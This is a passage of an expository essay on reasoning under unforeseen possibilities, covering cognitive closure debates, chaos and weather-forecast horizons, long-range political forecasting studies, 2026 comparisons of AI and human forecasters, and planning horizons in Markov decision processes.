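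Awareness Reflection forbids an agent from expecting her credences to rise or fall on average. If a builder expects that thinking of more problems will probably make him less confident of finishing on time, and sees no chance that it will make him more confident, he should be less confident now. But the principle permits large changes that balance out on average. Suppose the woman gives sunshine and cloud credences of 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for weather she has not thought of. She expects her credences in sunshine and cloud to become either 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6, with equal probability. Each averages 0.4, so she satisfies Awareness Reflection, even though she is certain that the ratio between them will change and that she will therefore violate Reverse Bayesianism.

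Steele and Stefánsson extend the idea to preferences. Suppose the woman wants to go to the beach but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she has thought of the missing weather. She should then be willing to pay now for a commitment that stops her from staying at home, and so would be paying to act on less understanding. They contrast her with a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy because he expects to forget the sleepless nights. His choice can be rational because he is guarding against a later decision made with a worse memory of what small children are like.

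All this applies only to an agent that can list its possible future credences and say how likely each one is. The agent need not know what it will discover, only how the discovery might affect its opinion of things it can already describe. That is still hard to do for a technology nobody has tried. The principle also doesn't cover experiences that would change how the agent thinks, such as taking a mind-altering drug. Even where it applies, it requires only that present and expected credences agree. A policy-maker can satisfy it by giving the unforeseen column either 1% or 30%, provided they expect to keep giving it that credence.

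### Where the values come from

Past surprises can help the policy-maker set the credence in the last column, but she also needs a value for that column. Steele and Stefánsson show how an observer could infer that value from her choices. If she would go ahead given any of the outcomes she can describe, but refuses overall, she must think going ahead is worse than refraining in the unforeseen cases. If her preferences are consistent enough, the observer can also work out how much worse. This recovers a value she already has, but does not tell her what it should be.

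They suggest that she can use experience for that. She might judge that the unforeseen results of major technological changes have mostly been harmful disruptions, and so give the column a negative value. Their own examples are more mixed. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the people who chose it over imported coal were not thinking of climate change, which later turned out to be one of the best reasons for their choice. In the 1920s Australia released a moth that destroyed an invasive cactus without becoming a pest itself, but some other introduced species did great harm. The policy-maker has to decide which of these cases hers resembles. Her experience may also lack the rare disaster that matters most, as the insurer's did.

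An agent's feelings about the unknown are another possible source. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) add an extra consequence, x, meaning "none of the above", to the agent's list of consequences. They prove that if her preferences meet certain consistency conditions, she acts as if she assigned x a probability and a value. A low value represents fear of the unknown, and a high value represents excitement about it.

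They illustrate this with two medicines, an old one with a long record and a new one that did better in trials but might have unknown side effects. Each can succeed, fail or lead to x, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and the agent can fully describe only the four in which neither leads to x. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6 and never leads to x. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7 and leads to x with probability 0.1. If the agent values x at −2, the new medicine is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, less than the old one's 0.6, so she takes the old one. She would choose the new one if she valued x above −1.

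Her choices can also show that she suspects a gap in her knowledge. If she would rather bet on the success of the new medicine than of the old one, but still takes the old one herself, she must have in mind some outcome besides success and failure. The theory's one restriction on such bets is that it must be possible to settle them. Nobody can deliver an unknown consequence x in a state where it isn't discovered, so Karni and Vierø let bets promise x only in states where it is.

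Steele and Stefánsson take Karni and Vierø to mean that the value of x measures how much the agent likes being surprised in general. They object that an agent should judge the unforeseen by the same kinds of consideration as anything else. They are surely right about solar radiation management. Otherwise, two policy-makers with the same evidence could choose differently just because one is more nervous, and nervousness is not evidence that the particles will do harm. A liking for surprise is a better reason for a choice when surprise is part of what the agent wants, as when someone goes to a film festival hoping to discover a new genre.

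A single probability for the unforeseen may also be more precise than the evidence justifies. *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2011) does not use such a probability. It describes an agent with *ignorance aversion*, who dislikes uncertainty caused by factors she is unaware of.

Karni and Vierø's theory also covers what happens when the agent discovers one of the missing consequences. Suppose she learns that a medicine can damage the liver. Each medicine now has four possible results, including a new "none of the above", so the nine states become 16. Like Reverse Bayesianism, the theory keeps the old probability ratios among the states she could already describe, so it has the same weakness. News of liver damage might make her doubt the trials, and therefore the odds of success against failure.

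The theory does not fix how likely an agent should think further surprises are. It can represent an agent whose credence in them falls after a discovery and one whose credence rises, and it counts both as rational. Explorers who found an unsuspected region of the Earth had less left to discover, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had been able to ask before. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the framework to decisions with long time horizons, in which an agent may make many discoveries before it learns the results of its first choice.

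## Whether animal limits show that higher minds have limits they cannot see

Some philosophers think that human beings can never grasp certain truths, just as a rat can never describe the mistake in a proof. They call this *cognitive closure*, the permanent inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts or theories that some truth requires. Policy-makers who allow for unforeseen side effects usually have a lesser limit in mind, since they expect that somebody will be able to describe the effects once they appear.

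### McGinn's argument from other animals

The philosopher Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, defended this idea by comparing humans with other animals. His argument has three premises:

1. Minds are products of biology, as bodies are, and different kinds have different strengths and blind spots.
2. A truth that one kind of mind can grasp may be closed to another. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp what an electron is, which monkeys cannot.
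3. What exists does not depend on what anyone can conceive. Electrons are real even though monkeys cannot think about them.

Human minds are products of biology too, so nothing guarantees that they can grasp every truth. Humans may be unable to understand some truths, just as monkeys cannot understand electrons. This is only a possibility, and the argument includes no example of a truth that humans cannot grasp.

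Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a species of people with a permanent mental age of nine. They would have a language and know a good deal, but they could never understand the general theory of relativity. If one of them suspected there were truths none of them could ever understand, he would be right, even if no cleverer beings had ever existed. Nagel thinks humans are probably in much the same position.

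The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, gives heredity as an example of a problem. Nobody knew its mechanism before the discovery of the structure of DNA, but it was never beyond human understanding. Chomsky expects some true theories to be mysteries because he thinks the capacity for science, like the capacity for language, is a biological faculty with its own scope and limits. He doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two.

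McGinn did name a mystery, which is how the brain produces consciousness. People can learn about their experiences through introspection, but not how these depend on the brain. When they observe the brain, they find an arrangement of things in space, and he holds that no such arrangement would explain an experience. Scientists also form concepts of things they cannot observe, but he thinks that data about the brain alone would never lead them to a concept that explains how experiences depend on it. A larger brain would not help anyone who still formed concepts in these ways. But scientists can also compare these data with what people report about their experiences, and McGinn does not show that this could never suggest a new kind of concept.

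### Whether the animal has to understand the question

In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Dennett (1991) objected that a monkey is a poor model for a puzzled philosopher. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons any more than it can understand the answers, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness, so Dennett asked McGinn for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but cannot understand the answer.

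The philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued that no creature can understand a problem without being able to conceive of its possible solutions. He holds that understanding a question requires knowing what would count as an answer, as Bevandić (2017) explains in *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*. Someone who understands "What is John's weight?" need not know his weight, but she must understand that "150 pounds" is a possible answer and "yes" is not.

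That requirement is too strong. Erhan Demircioğlu replied that a person who could count only to ten might understand the question about John's weight without understanding the number 150. Similarly, a child can ask where something is even if the full answer involves relativity. People can know roughly what kind of answer they want without being able to understand the correct one.

In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioğlu (2016) answered the objection about monkeys. He pointed out that some closure in animals has nothing to do with questions. A colour-blind animal cannot detect redness, but not for lack of language, since other animals see red without understanding any questions about it. Humans might be closed to some property in the same way, however good they are at asking questions. This blocks the objection, but the example concerns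 perception rather than theory, and a colour-blind physicist can still learn a great deal about red light.

Dennett's remark about the monkey strengthens the case for limits that a mind cannot see. A mind that lacked the concepts to ask a question would not be baffled by it, so people with this limit would feel as untroubled as the monkey. In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn later named the possibility that there are questions humans are not equipped to ask. Dennett could reply that language has made humans too different from monkeys for the comparison to show much. But Nagel's people have a language, and they would probably never think to ask most of the questions that arise within relativity.

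### Extending a mind with tools and other people

Vlerick argues that biological limits on thinking do not by themselves put any truth out of reach. One reason is that different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. He imagines one creature that locates a point in space with coordinates and another that divides space into frames and each frame into smaller ones. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can locate the same point just as precisely.

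The other reason is that people extend their thinking with writing, mathematics, instruments and the work of earlier scientists. Vlerick compares judging what humans can know by the brain's innate abilities to judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. McGinn had compared closure to the human inability to fly, and Vlerick answers that people fly in aeroplanes. These aids have also helped people overturn ideas that once seemed built into thought. Kant believed that humans could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein devised a theory in which they are neither.

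McGinn might reply that people lack the right kind of concept, and that tools only add processing power. The example of Einstein suggests that tools can also help people form new kinds of concept. Vlerick still accepts that some truths may be out of reach.

People can also have a correct theory and never feel that they understand it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish between being unable to represent a truth and being unable to grasp it intuitively. Physicists can describe the behaviour of particles accurately with quantum mechanics, even if nobody can make intuitive sense of a particle that is in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, which may be only a failure of intuition.

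Conversely, a false theory can make perfect intuitive sense. For centuries, astronomers understood Ptolemy's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, and did not feel that anything was missing. A mind unable to grasp the truth about some subject could be just as comfortable with a false theory, and it could not then rely on bafflement to find its limits.

*The end of science?* (2020) challenges anyone who declares something a mystery to show that no possible combination of aids to thinking would bring people closer to a solution. This is a fair demand of McGinn, who claims to have found a particular mystery. But nobody can list all future tools, so nobody could meet the challenge, and the failure to meet it is not evidence that every truth is within reach. A tool also helps only a mind that can use it. A monkey with a pencil is still far from understanding electrons, and there may be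 tools that humans could neither invent nor learn to use.

### Wolpert's arguments

The physicist David Wolpert proved that every device for answering questions about the world has some fact it cannot infer. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question. He asks whether humans are also unable to conceive of something equally basic to understanding the world.

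His first argument is that natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive, because a brain uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ. If a full understanding of physics requires some ability that did not help early humans survive and was not a by-product of one that did, humans would lack that ability.

The argument depends heavily on that supposition, which is nearly the same as its conclusion. Humans also have abilities far beyond what their ancestors needed, such as doing particle physics. Wolpert suggests that people developed these abilities through a feedback loop in which aids to thinking improved technology, which in turn provided better aids. But he doubts that the loop has produced any wholly new kind of ability.

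His second argument is statistical. No other species that has ever lived could fully understand physical reality, since human science already contains things that none of them could understand. Wolpert applies Laplace's *rule of succession*, the rule that the simple counting forecaster used to predict the next bit. The rule starts by treating every possible rate θ, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. If all n cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is the average of θ, weighted by how likely each θ made that run:

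∫θⁿ⁺¹ dθ ÷ ∫θⁿ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

| Other species examined, all with limits | Chance that humans have limits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, or 67% |
| 8 | 9/10, or 90% |
| 98 | 99/100, or 99% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% |

Wolpert admits that the argument is crude but still concludes that humans are overwhelmingly likely to have limits of this kind. The calculation does not justify that conclusion, because it treats humans as just another species, although they differ from other species in exactly the abilities at issue. Applied to eight species that have never written a book, the same rule would give a 90% chance that humans have not written one either. If only species that do science count, there are no earlier cases, and with n = 0 the rule gives a chance of one half, which is just its starting assumption.

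The cases are not independent either. Examining a second species of mouse adds very little to what the first showed about the limits of minds. If all other species fail because they lack language, a billion failures may be hardly more evidence than one, in which case the rule would give about 67%.

There is also a selection effect. The cleverest species on a planet would find that every other species had limits, whether or not it had limits itself. If it had none, applying the rule would lead it to conclude wrongly that it almost certainly did. The evidence is equally likely in both cases, so it cannot help humans decide which case is theirs.

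Wolpert has a better argument from the history of life. The intelligence of the most intelligent species has grown over time, and so has the range of mental abilities across all species. There is no obvious reason for this growth to have ended with humans. The argument does not treat humans as typical, and it gives some reason to expect more capable minds in the future. It leaves open whether those minds would have ideas humans could not learn.

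He also argues from hierarchies in mathematics. Stronger axioms close some of the gaps that Gödel found in formal systems, but each stronger system has gaps of its own. Computers form a similar hierarchy. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A computer connected to an *oracle*, a hypothetical device that always answers this question for ordinary programs, still could not answer it for every computer with such an oracle. That would require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. Wolpert infers that however far people extend their minds, more powerful minds are conceivable.

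Nobody has found a physical device that works as an oracle, so there may be no minds at the higher levels. An AI system running on an ordinary computer would be at the same level as a person with pencil and paper, though much faster. People can also say exactly what an oracle would do, which makes its answers known unknowns. Because people can describe these limits, Wolpert sets them aside when he turns to what humans cannot conceive.

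Wolpert's remaining suspicion concerns the form of human mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of finite strings of symbols, and human speech has the same form. He finds it suspicious that the whole of reality should fit the way people talk. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also think that scent trails could describe all of reality. Mathematicians do study infinitely long proofs, but they define and reason about them in finite sentences.

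The suspicion that people have limits they cannot see is reasonable but hard to test, because their descriptions would fit everything they could describe whether or not there was anything else. Wolpert acknowledges that his essay is also a finite series of sentences, so by its own argument it may be incomplete.

### Deutsch's claim that human explanation is universal

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained, so there is no higher kind of understanding that they lack. He draws on the theory of computation. A pocket calculator can do only a few tasks, but a machine with the right small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch thinks humans have passed a similar threshold and other animals have not, so animals'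 limits are no guide to ours. A more advanced mind might be faster or have a better memory, but people could make up the difference with computers.

If Deutsch is right, humans do not belong in the same group as rats and monkeys, and both McGinn's comparison and Wolpert's use of the rule of succession fail. But the universality of computers is not enough to show that he is right. A person with unlimited paper could work through any program by hand, but one difficulty is the time it would take. If one second of a more powerful mind's thought took 10¹⁵ steps, a person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce it. A computer could do it much faster, but its owner might not understand the result.

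Carrying out the steps of a thought is also different from understanding it. Some universal machines, which can carry out any computation given enough memory and time, have only a couple of dozen rules. If a very patient chimpanzee learned to move counters according to rules like these, it could, with enough counters and time, simulate a physicist thinking about electrons, but it would still know nothing about electrons. A person working through the thoughts of a more powerful mind might understand just as little.

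Finally, someone has to find the right concepts. A universal machine can run a program that contains the correct theory, but there are 2^1,000 programs of 1,000 bits, or about 10^301, and nobody could try them all. People search only a tiny fraction of them, guided by the ideas they already have, and universality does not guarantee that this fraction includes the correct theory.

Deutsch's claim is about creating explanations, which is more than running programs, and he can cite several centuries of scientific success in support. That success is good evidence that humans can understand much more than any other animal can. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing humans can't understand, because the record contains only the explanations that people found.

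Deutsch also argues that believing some things are beyond human understanding, even with the help of computers, amounts to believing in the supernatural. This does not follow. McGinn, for example, thinks that consciousness has a natural explanation, no more miraculous than that of how the liver produces bile, but that humans cannot reach it.

### How a mind could detect its own closure

Long failure to solve a problem is the most obvious sign of closure, but McGinn accepts that it is not conclusive. A problem that someone will solve next year may look the same today as one that nobody will ever solve. *The end of inquiry?* discusses whether a final halt in science would feel like hitting a brick wall or slowly sinking into a swamp. A gradual halt would be harder to recognise, because researchers could always hope that the next small step would lead somewhere.

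People have also been wrong about where the limits are. Besides Kant on space and time, McGinn mentions John Locke, who believed that humans could never have a true science of matter. These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims of closure, but the record is one-sided, because solving a problem refutes a false claim of closure, while a problem that really is closed to humans will only ever look like one they haven't solved yet.

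Wolpert proposes asking other minds whether there are things humans cannot conceive of. These minds could be animals whose communication people learn to interpret, extraterrestrials, or more capable biological or artificial successors, which he thinks are likely to arrive within 50 to 100 years. A person could understand the answer "yes" without understanding what those things were. But she would need a reason to believe it, and the best reason would be that the other mind kept succeeding where she failed.

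A person can recognise that a more capable mind will succeed without following how. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess champion Garry Kasparov. An ordinary player cannot predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can confidently predict that he will beat a weak opponent. Chess ratings make such predictions precise without anyone having to foresee a move. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 91% of the available points.

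A player who loses 20 games in a row to a stranger therefore has good evidence that the stranger is better. If the two were equally good and no games were drawn, she would lose all 20 about once in a million times. She should be more careful if she picks out a winner after seeing the results. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them gets all ten right by luck.

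Losing at chess does not show that a mind is closed to anything, however. The loser has all the concepts of the game and may have searched too few moves. In other contests, the winner may have had better information. The stronger agent could test for closure by explaining its method. If the weaker agent can then use the method on new cases, it lacked only information or search. If it can still only repeat the answers it was given, despite many different explanations and every available tool, that is some evidence of closure, though a better teacher might yet succeed.

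Nagel's people could discover a limit to their understanding if visitors gave them two satellite navigation systems, one with corrections from the theory of relativity and one without. They could see that the first gave their position correctly, while the second drifted by several kilometres a day. If every attempt to teach them the theory failed, they would have good reason to think that the visitors understood something they could not.

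But this works only because the people know where they are and can tell which system is right. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return sees someone sitting still and cannot tell whether the work is going well. Fish in a dammed river may notice that there is less water, but they do not recognise that people caused the change. If a superior agent had aims that humans could not conceive of, humans might likewise notice the effects and mistake them for chance or bad weather.

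## How quickly prediction fails with distance in time

A machine stores a number between 0 and 1 as a string of binary digits, such as 0.1011001…. Every minute it prints the first digit after the point, deletes it, and shifts the rest one place to the left. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works and has measured the first 20 digits can predict the next 20 outputs perfectly. She has no idea what the 21st will be, even though she knows it must be 0 or 1 and nothing about the machine is random.

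Ten more binary digits would make her measurement about a thousand times as precise (2^10 = 1,024), but she could predict only ten minutes further ahead. Deleting the first digit each minute doubles the number and drops the whole part, so any error in her measurement also doubles. Systems in which small errors grow like this are *chaotic*.

### How an error grows

In a chaotic system, a small initial error E₀ grows after a time t to about:

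E(t) = E₀ × e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size M. Setting E(t) equal to M and solving for t gives the time T at which this happens:

T = ln(M/E₀) / λ

For example, if errors in a temperature forecast double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per day. If the forecast is useless once it is 10 degrees out, it lasts this long:

| Initial error | Days until the error reaches 10 degrees |
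|---|---|
| 1 degree | 3.3 |
| 0.001 degrees | 13.3 |
| 0.000001 degrees | 23.3 |

Each thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about ten days, however good the measurement already was, because the forecast's error grows by the same proportion each day. A clock's error grows by the same amount each day, so a clock that gains a second a day is a minute fast after 60 days, and one that is a thousand times better takes 60,000 days, or about 164 years.

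The formula holds only while the error is small. Temperatures stay within a certain range, so the error stops growing once the forecast is no closer to the real weather than the weather on the same date in a random year. Well before then, the average for the date becomes a better prediction than the forecast. The *foresight horizon* is the distance into the future beyond which an agent's predictions are no better than a simple baseline such as this average. An agent that recognises its horizon can still give useful probabilities for events beyond it. If it rains on 30% of days in early June, the agent can give a 30% chance of rain for 3 June next year and be well calibrated.

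### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error of one degree grows to about seven degrees in two weeks.

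In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better instruments could not extend the limit much. Errors about small features, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors about large features, and then cause errors about the large ones too. If halving the initial error adds a day of foresight, the next halving adds half a day, the one after that adds a quarter, and so on, then no number of halvings will add more than two days in total. This limit is much stricter than the one in the table, where every improvement adds the same amount.

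Critics later noted that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, and he came to agree. Researchers have since run more realistic models twice from almost identical starting conditions. The differences between the runs stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead weather can be predicted using GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecasts with the actual weather and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the conditions to fit 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

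Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments relied on knowing the weather that followed. Similarly, anyone who has watched the binary machine for 40 minutes can write down a starting number that would have predicted all 40 digits, but still cannot predict the next one. The adjustments also had to be so fine that Vonich and Hakim needed 64-bit arithmetic, instead of the ordinary 32-bit, to get past 14 days. Some of the adjustments merely compensated for GraphCast's faults. The same starting conditions reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast, but by only 21% in a different model, Pangu-Weather.

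The result is still evidence against an absolute barrier at two weeks, because if there were one, no starting conditions could produce an accurate forecast beyond it. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than meteorologists have assumed. Experiments with GraphCast cannot settle this, because its grid points are about 110 kilometres apart at the equator and it doesn't represent small features. GraphCast is also chaotic. When Vonich and Hakim ran it from almost identical starting conditions, the differences between the forecasts soon began to double about once a day. Even if there is no barrier, a forecaster using GraphCast might therefore need measurements a thousand times more accurate to extend a forecast by ten days.

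### Limits that better measurement would not remove

Perfect measurement would remove the limit set by chaos, but an agent might still be unable to learn the outcome early. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. A player can know the rules and the starting pattern exactly. But people have built working computers inside the game, so a general method for skipping ahead would provide a shortcut for every computation. Computer scientists have proved that some computations have no substantial shortcut, so the only way to predict their results is to run them.

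How far ahead an agent can predict such a system depends on its speed. If it works through the steps ten times as fast as the system does, it will be nine days ahead after one day's work. At a thousand times the speed, it will be 999 days ahead. Its lead therefore grows roughly in proportion to its speed, unlike the gain from extra precision in a chaotic system.

Societies are harder to predict because people respond to predictions, as the burglar did when the police published theirs. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by prompting people to withdraw their money. A forecast that a country will build nuclear weapons can lead other governments to prevent it, and a warning 20 years in advance gives them more time. But reactions can also make the future more predictable. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation above 2%, 2% becomes a safer forecast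 of inflation in ten years' time.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that new knowledge makes history unpredictable:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover in the future, because anyone who could state a future discovery today would already have made it.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history scientifically.

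The second premise of Popper's argument resembles the reason the man with the driveway could not know that what he had overlooked was the regulations. The premise is convincing when applied to the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that a discovery will happen. A doctor can expect a better treatment for some disease within 20 years without knowing its formula. Some outcomes also depend very little on new knowledge. Popper's argument therefore rules out detailed predictions about a society that keeps making important discoveries, but not all long-range forecasts.

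Even when forecasters can describe a discovery in advance, they may badly misjudge when it will come. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and AI solved one within months. Events that good forecasters give a 5% chance should sometimes happen, so this case proves little by itself. But Alexander adds that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

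### Forecasts made decades in advance

To find the horizon for political forecasts, researchers have to compare old forecasts with what happened, because they have no formula for it like the one for chaos. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found most old forecasts very hard to score. A forecast from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A more precise forecast from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources gave different figures for the true number, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

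Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so researchers cannot check their calibration. The old studies usually lacked a simple baseline, so a forecaster could build a good record by predicting only obvious things. Many of the studies had no plan for checking the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoids several of these problems. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirty-four people answered a similar set of questions in 1997, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Some forecasters were subject specialists and others were well-educated generalists.

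The study used the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The baseline in the table gives every candidate event the same probability, the proportion that happened. It is hard to beat because it uses a proportion nobody could have known in advance.

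| Question | Years ahead | Events that happened | Baseline | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

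At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the baseline's. They gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a nuclear power within that time, and 9% to the rest. On borders, specialists did no better than generalists. Both groups beat the baseline by about a third at five and ten years, but by only about an eighth at 25. The foresight horizon was therefore well beyond 25 years for the nuclear specialists, and probably not far beyond 25 years for anyone forecasting borders.

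Specialist knowledge does not always improve predictions over shorter periods either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022 and whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Subject experts and *superforecasters* (people with outstanding forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall.

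Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, so their results don't show how well people can forecast elections or inventions 25 years ahead. The samples were also small, and the same few events decided most of the scores, so a single different event could have changed the ranking. For example, in 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance, on average, that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13%. The specialists scored better because no one did, but they would have scored worse if someone had.

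### Whether forecasters know their own horizon

A forecaster who knows how far ahead she can predict becomes less confident as her accuracy falls, until she gives only the baseline estimate. On average, the forecasters in Tetlock and colleagues' study came fairly close to doing this. Their mean estimate that a border would change rose from about 7% at five years to 20% at 25 years, while the proportion of borders that did change rose from 10% to 23%. On nuclear weapons, their estimates were two percentage points too high at five years, about right at ten and six points too high at 25.

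However, an average can hide errors in opposite directions, and the forecasters did not always extend their own estimates consistently to longer periods. If someone sees a 20% risk in the next five years and expects the same risk in each later five-year period, the total risk is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over 25 years. Most forecasters whose five-year estimate was 10% or more raised it by less than this calculation requires. They may have expected the risk to decline, but Tetlock and colleagues suspect the forecasters stayed too close to their first number.

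Some AI systems are worse at lowering their confidence as they predict further ahead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested general-purpose models that forecast a series of numbers, such as electricity demand. To forecast far ahead, these models predict a short stretch, treat that prediction as data and predict the next stretch from it. All of them were consistently overconfident over long periods, though much less so when they predicted a longer stretch at a time.

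If a price moves up or down by about $1 a day at random, after 25 days it will typically be about $5 from where it started (√25 = 5). A program that treats each day's best guess as a fact, and allows only for the last day's movement, will still give an uncertainty of $1 for day 25, so its range will be five times too narrow.

Language models may have a similar problem with questions about world events. *LEAP* (2026) compares a model that answers a single prompt with a method that combines several judgements. The single-prompt model was more overconfident by 13.3 percentage points at the shortest distances in time and by 23.3 points at the longest. These figures are differences between the two methods, so they do not show how much of the increase came from the single-prompt model becoming more overconfident. They do suggest that a model's awareness of how far ahead it can predict depends partly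 on how someone asks for the forecast.

### AI forecasters and skilled humans in 2026

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as very skilled humans on short-range questions. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team trailed by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In the next tournament the gap was 0.26 points, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

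Other comparisons gave similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems.

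All these results concern the near future. The spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that those resolved so far are mostly the shortest-term ones. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in finding weaknesses in the benchmark, but it is right here, since a ten-year question from 2024 cannot resolve before 2034.

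Researchers cannot avoid the wait by giving today's models the questions from 1997, because the models' training text reveals what happened. They could train a model only on text written before 1998, though it would have far less to learn from. In the meantime, they could ask current systems about the same kind of event one week, one month and six months ahead, and check whether stated confidence falls as fast as accuracy. If a system failed this test, its stated confidence in its forecasts for 2050 would be a poor guide to their accuracy.

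## How far ahead to plan with an incomplete model

Suppose a robot has a plan of 20 steps, and each step has a 95% chance of going as its model of the world predicts. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 36% chance of going as predicted (0.95^20). With 50 steps, the chance is about 8%. For a 50-step plan to have a 90% chance, each step would need a 99.8% chance.

The errors add up in this way even without the effect found in chaotic systems, where each error makes the next one larger. But a plan can still succeed when events don't go as predicted. A traveller who misses a train can often take the next one, and the robot can stop after any step, check where it is and plan again. The robot therefore has to decide how far ahead it is worth planning.

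### Why errors grow with the horizon

Researchers usually study this question with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A *policy* specifies which action to take in each state.

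An agent weights future rewards using a *discount factor*, γ, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for almost nothing, while with 0.99 it still counts for 37% of an immediate one. The discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers treat this number as the agent's effective horizon.

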